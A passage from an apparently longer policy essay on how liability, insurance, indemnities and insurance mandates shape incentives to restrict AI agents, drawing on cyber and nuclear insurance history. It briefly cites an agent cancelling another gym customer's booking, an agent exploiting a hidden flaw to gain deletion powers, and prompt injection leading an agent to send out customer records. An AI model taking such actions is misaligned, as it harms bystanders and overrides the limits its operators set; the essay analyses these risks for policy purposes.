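| No deployment | Staff do the work themselves | Harm from agents that customers or rivals use |

Most of these would not have helped in the gym case. The agent needed the booking site to do its job, it spent no money, and it seems to have used an ordinary customer's access. An approval step would have helped only if it described the effect on the other customer. Andrew might have confirmed "move me up the waiting list", because he had just asked for that, but he would have had more reason to stop at "cancel another customer's place". Operators who want approval to work therefore have to require it for each consequential action and make the software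 show what the action does to other people.

Only those who train a model can teach it to leave security flaws alone, or to stop and ask when the permitted way of doing a task fails. A developer can also look for misuse across all its customers, while each operator sees only its own customers. An operator can put filters around a model but cannot reliably predict what the model will do when the filters block it.

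As a rough guide, liability could lead operators to limit an agent when the limit is easy for them to impose. An operator who let an agent delete customer records without approval could easily have withheld that power, so making the operator pay encourages the right precaution. But if the agent used a hidden flaw to obtain that power, the operator may be in the same position as the user in Weil's phishing example, whose only option was to stop using agents.

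### Whether organisations use these limits

Surveys show that many organisations supervise AI loosely. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents at organisations that used generative AI said that employees reviewed everything it produced before use, and about as many said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. Respondents in legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees reviewed everything. This fits the idea that liability encourages checking, since professionals are personally answerable for their work, but their clients and training also encourage it.

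Anthropic published more direct evidence on agents in February 2026. It examined actions that customers' agents took through its commercial service and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic inferred these safeguards from the traffic and could not see how well they worked. About half of the activity was software development, where people can usually undo a mistake, so the figures may not apply to agents that deal with customers or money.

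People also relax these limits as they gain experience. In about 20% of sessions, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval each time. Experienced users did so in over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in, which works for a programming mistake but would have been too late for the gym's other customer.

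None of this shows why organisations set the limits they do. A business that could not be sued would still have reason to restrict an agent that might delete its files or spend its money. The clearest evidence about liability comes from a survey of European companies that the European Commission ordered in 2020. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, liability for possible damage was the most commonly named external obstacle, at 43%. Fear of liability may therefore have delayed some companies' first use of AI. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and companies may have answered in the hope of a more favourable law. The survey also did not establish whether companies that adopted AI limited what their systems could do because they feared liability.

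## How insurance and contracts change the pressure

A court can order a business to pay for harm its AI agent caused, but the business may lose almost nothing because its insurer pays the victim or a contract shifts the cost to a supplier or customer. Both arrangements are common, and they change who has a reason to restrict the agent.

### A premium in place of damages

An insured business pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays for its accidents. Suppose an agent places orders for a company's clients, and its mistakes cost them an expected $50,000 a year. A spending limit would reduce that to $10,000 but lose the company $15,000 of profit. If the company pays its own damages, it will set the limit. With full insurance at a flat premium of $60,000, the limit saves the company nothing, so it won't set one.

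The insurer can restore the incentive only if it can find out whether the company has limited its agent. It might then charge less for agents with a limit, refuse to cover those without one, or make the company pay the first part of every loss. Discounts may be too small to work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security. On this premium, that is at most $15,000, which barely covers the company's lost profit, although the limit would save the insurer $40,000 in claims.

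Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance can reduce harm more than liability alone would. An insurer cannot improve on a company that already takes the right precautions, so insurance helps only when something, such as insolvency, overconfidence or a race for customers, makes companies too careless. The insurer's efforts to reduce harm must also outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but he includes cases where insurance failed as well as cases where it worked.

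In one success, American drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, even though they were already safer than average. Insurance seems to have increased frequent, minor pollution or barely reduced it, but it did reduce rarer disasters such as leaks from storage tanks.

### What an insurer needs

Trout's conditions for success concern the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Developers of the most advanced models meet only some of them:

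| Condition | Why it helps | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | Inspecting each one is worth the cost | Met |
| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm pays better than arguing about blame | Mostly not met in the United States |
| Large policies | Insurers pay most attention to policies above about $100 million | Not met by dedicated AI policies so far |
| Accidents, not crimes | Criminals adapt, and insurance can attract them | Met for agents that go wrong, not for misuse |
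| Harm that appears quickly | Premiums can respond to bad behaviour | Varies with the harm |
| Stable law and technology | Past losses are a guide to future ones | Not met |
| A specialist insurer, or one its customers own | It knows the industry and gains from safety research | Not met for catastrophes |
| Little competition between insurers | Rivals cannot copy its safety work and undercut it | Not met |

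Liability insurers can lower their costs either by preventing accidents or by helping customers escape blame. A negligence rule gives them more opportunity to do the second, which is why Trout prefers strict liability. He also warns that an insurer covering a whole industry under negligence might want to keep safety standards low, because more of its customers would count as negligent under a stricter standard. Such an insurer would help careless companies catch up on safety but might discourage the safest ones from improving further.

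Insurers also have to estimate how likely a new kind of disaster is. Trout finds that they do reasonably well with dangers they have already thought about. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with Covid-19, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Nobody had priced in an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Developers and researchers have already named many possible AI disasters, so insurers could at least start from a list.

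Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout concedes much of this but replies that insurers can still see how large a company's operations are and which industries use its products. If premiums were based on those facts, a company would pay more as it did more, even if being careful earned it no discount. This would fill a gap in negligence law, which mostly ignores how much of an activity a company does, but it would give the company no reason to choose a restricted agent over an unrestricted one.

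### What insurers do about AI now

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered its accidents by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the hacking losses that insurers once covered without having priced them. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation. Another removes cover only for injuries such as defamation, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and finished work.

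Some large insurers wrote their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Approval only permits an insurer to use a clause, and in July a lawyer told Jergler that how much insurers use them might stay unclear until customers renewed their policies. By August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cited 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover bad advice and faulty work.

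An exclusion puts the loss back on the business, which should make it more careful if it knows about the exclusion. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, the founder of an AI risk company, who says that most companies do not. The standard clause also excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI whether the system can only suggest text or can move money by itself. A business therefore can't get its old cover back by restricting its agent, and would have to stop using generative AI for that work. Lyons expects disputes over how far the phrase reaches. For example, if an engineer uses AI to help design a ladder that collapses and injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of the AI.

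Companies can also buy policies written for AI. Trout and colleagues describe cover for false output, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to offer the closest thing to insurance that limits what an AI system may do, but there are no results yet. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million and wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. Such an insurer would not have to rely on the customer's description of its safeguards. It would also have good reason to find a sensible limit,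 because it would lose money if it blocked too little and customers if it blocked too much.

Other insurers could ask for limits without running the software. Trout and colleagues suggest asking applicants whether their staff know the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, access private data, and send messages or make important changes. An agent that does all three could follow a hostile instruction hidden on a web page and send out a customer's records. The rule limits what an agent can do, but it is meant to prevent attacks. It would have prevented the cancelled gym booking only if the user had chosen to give up the agent's power to make changes.

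Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses that start in the underlying model. Three developers supply more than 80% of business use, so one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. The exclusion makes sense for insurers, but it would leave operators covered only for their own mistakes, not the developer's. An operator can do little about a hidden fault in the model except switch developers, stop using AI, or ask the developer to agree to pay for the losses.

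Developers have trouble buying enough insurance for themselves. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that its policies may not cover a catastrophe and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company's insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Ordinary policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurance therefore does little to reduce developers' fear of causing a disaster, but insurers are also not inspecting developers to prevent one.

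### The record in cyber insurance

Insurers have covered losses from hacking for about three decades, with mixed results. They eventually made customers adopt basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But few insisted on it while they were competing hard for customers. Trout and colleagues think earlier demands could have reduced the harm from the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded money. Insurers also relied on annual questionnaires, which customers often filled in wrongly and which soon went out of date.

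The cyber insurance market stayed small, and insurance pays for somewhere between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. Even an insured company recovers only about 28% of its losses in an average breach. It bears the rest itself and so still has a strong reason to prevent breaches, which means moral hazard is probably modest. An insurer that pays so little also has less influence over the customer.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the better insurers reduced losses. Among large cyber insurers in 2019, claims as a share of premiums were 53 percentage points lower in the lowest quarter than in the highest. The gap grew to 74 points in 2020, as ransomware spread. In a German survey, insured companies' losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% in the economy as a whole. Neither comparison shows that insurance made companies safer, because good insurers may choose safer customers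 and careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance.

The insurer's response to a breach is more worrying. The customer calls the insurer's hotline, and the insurer brings in a lawyer known as a breach coach, who hires the technicians. American law generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer, so having the lawyer hire the technicians can help keep their findings from people who sue. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff, who found that lawyers hired by insurers hid damaging information, which lowered the customer's liability but increased the risk of harm. Engineers who could have prevented another breach may never see a proper account of what went wrong.

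The incentive here is to make accidents harder to trace, and the insurer organises the effort. Trout and colleagues expect the same with AI. They want insurers to demand a full technical report before settling a major claim, and governments to require companies to disclose serious incidents. Mandatory disclosure looks more promising, because an insurer would hesitate to demand a report that could lose the case.

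AI may be easier to insure than hacking in one respect. A criminal who learns that a company is insured may demand a larger ransom, whereas insurance has no such effect on an agent that deletes files by mistake. But insurers cannot just reuse their cyber checklists. Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. She sells risk evidence to insurers, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but passwords and backups would clearly do little about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

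### Nuclear power

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, directed claims to the plant's operator, and limited what the industry would have to pay. Insurers pooled their money in a single body, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Operators later had to promise to contribute money after a serious accident at any plant. In 2024 this insurance and the promised contributions came to about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage above that.

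The nuclear insurers behave much like regulators. They employ engineers, inspect plants and charge premiums that vary by up to about 40% depending on what they find. Their ratings tend to agree with the government regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index. A 1981 study worked out from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years and the government's implies one every 200 years. Later experience showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

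After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, and an institute to inspect each other's plants. Serious incidents became much rarer. Trout and colleagues give insurance part of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much insurance contributed. Because public officials, not insurers, decide whether a reactor may run, this history supports adding insurance to licensing but offers little evidence on whether insurance could replace it.

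The liability limit weakens deterrence as insolvency does, because operators pay nothing for damage above $16 billion. Trout accepts some limit for AI because it would make insurance cheaper, and he doubts that raising the limit beyond a high enough figure would make companies do much more for safety.

Reactors stay much the same for decades, which gave nuclear insurers another advantage over AI insurers. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing an AI agent, using it and learning from it takes about eight months, compared with some 50 years for a nuclear plant. An inspector's report on a model could be out of date before the policy expires.

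### Disclaimers and indemnities

Contracts can move losses from a developer to its customers, or from customers to the developer. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 moved losses to customers in two ways. They capped what the company would owe a user at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the past twelve months, whichever was greater. They also required business customers to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its losses if someone else sued over the customer's use of the service.

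Under the cap, a business that pays $2,400 a year and loses $500,000 through a faulty answer bears at least $497,600 of the loss. It therefore has strong reason to check answers and restrict what the system can access. OpenAI has little reason to prevent that loss, except that the customer may leave. Hay and Spier's theory suggests that this works well if the customer can pay, can judge how safe the system is, and can take the necessary precaution, but badly if only training the model differently would have prevented the harm.

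The liability cap binds only people who accepted the developer's terms. The person who lost a gym place to someone else's agent had not accepted them, and neither had Hugging Face. Such victims can still sue the developer, but the developer can then recover the money from its customer under the indemnity. If that customer is a small firm with no money, the developer ends up paying, so it has more reason to care about what its poorest customers do with the model than about what its richest do.

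Developers also indemnify their customers. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI's output, provided that they used the content filters built into its products. That condition gave customers a reason to keep a limit in place, as an insurer's terms might, which an unconditional promise would not have done. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses indemnities with no upper limit, which could leave a developer paying for its customers' carelessness as well as its own mistakes.

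Large companies can negotiate such terms, but individuals and small businesses usually have to accept them or go without, and bystanders never see them. Tsoy's result about dividing liability assumes the parties can bargain, but a bystander cannot offer a developer money for a safer agent.

### Requiring insurance, or voiding the contracts

Weil wants the insurance requirement to rise with capability. Trout would apply a mandate only to the few leading developers and only to named catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. Trout would not let these developers use a captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself, because a captive would not challenge its owner's judgment. He expects much less from a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million, because he thinks insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes if the law allowed, and wait for claims before working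 out what to charge.

If the required insurance cover rose with a model's capability, developers would pay more for more capable models before anyone was hurt. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover to cost 6% to 10% of the limit a year. At 6%, raising the required cover from $100 million to $300 million when a model passes some threshold would cost its developer another $12 million a year. The developer would then have a reason to stay below the threshold unless the extra abilities earned more than that. It would have less reason to restrict access to a model above the threshold, unless the insurer charged less for restricted models. Like the Texas bond rule, the requirement might mainly drive out small companies.

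Even if insurers price risk perfectly, developers might not choose enough safety. Suppose the developer with $5 billion in assets, whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, must buy $2 billion of cover from an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The developer then bears the expected cost of $7 billion in losses, partly through the premium. Under the basic safety regime, it expects to pay $10 million plus 1% of $7 billion, or $80 million. The $50 million regime halves the risk but brings the total to $85 million, so the developer still chooses the basic one. It would switch if the law required more than $3 billion of cover. The $200 million regime would be worthwhile only with $32.5 billion of cover, and Trout thinks no company can buy more than about $20 billion.

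The insurer has no reason to make the $200 million regime a condition of the policy. It can lose only the $2 billion it has promised, so the better regime would lower its expected claims by just $18 million, while the developer would have to spend another $190 million. Trout thinks the largest AI companies could pay $20 billion, so his case doesn't rest on insolvency. He expects insurers to help mainly because the managers of young, optimistic companies neglect the risk of disasters, while insurers would employ people to think about it. This is plausible, but his evidence for it comes from other industries.

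Ordinary insurers would probably not sell $2 billion of such cover, so requiring it would in effect be a ban. Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers pool their money if the developers refuse. Dattani (2026), who works at the same company as Trout, also proposes a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and share safety research. Members would pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to object to reckless releases. But they would also be competitors judging each other's products, and their shared insurer might prefer lenient standards. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries instead that scarce insurance is holding AI back, and wants government help to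 build up the market.

Legislatures could also change the contracts rather than the insurance. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, asserts that developers routinely push liability onto businesses with little ability to test or safeguard the model. It would void any promise by a distributor or deployer to cover a developer's liability under the act. Suppose an agent destroys $1 million of a stranger's records, and a court holds the developer responsible for 70% of the harm and the operator for 30%. If the operator has promised to cover the developer's liability, it pays the full $1 million. If that promise is void, the developer pays $700,000 and has a reason to train the agent differently, while the operator pays $300,000 and still has a reason to limit the agent's permissions.

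The developer could respond by raising its fees. Careful and careless operators would then pay the same increase, but careless ones would still owe more when something went wrong. The ban doesn't cover promises that developers make to their customers, so developers could go on offering protection like Microsoft's. They could also still buy insurance, because the bill voids promises from businesses that supply or use the model, not from insurers.

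A separate clause would void terms of service that waive or limit claims under the act, or that decide in advance where users must bring them. This would help people who cannot negotiate the terms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. In the United States, many terms of service send disputes to private arbitration rather than court, and the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that try to stop this. A state that passed the bill could probably protect users' right to full damages, but Congress might have to act before users could seek those damages from a jury.
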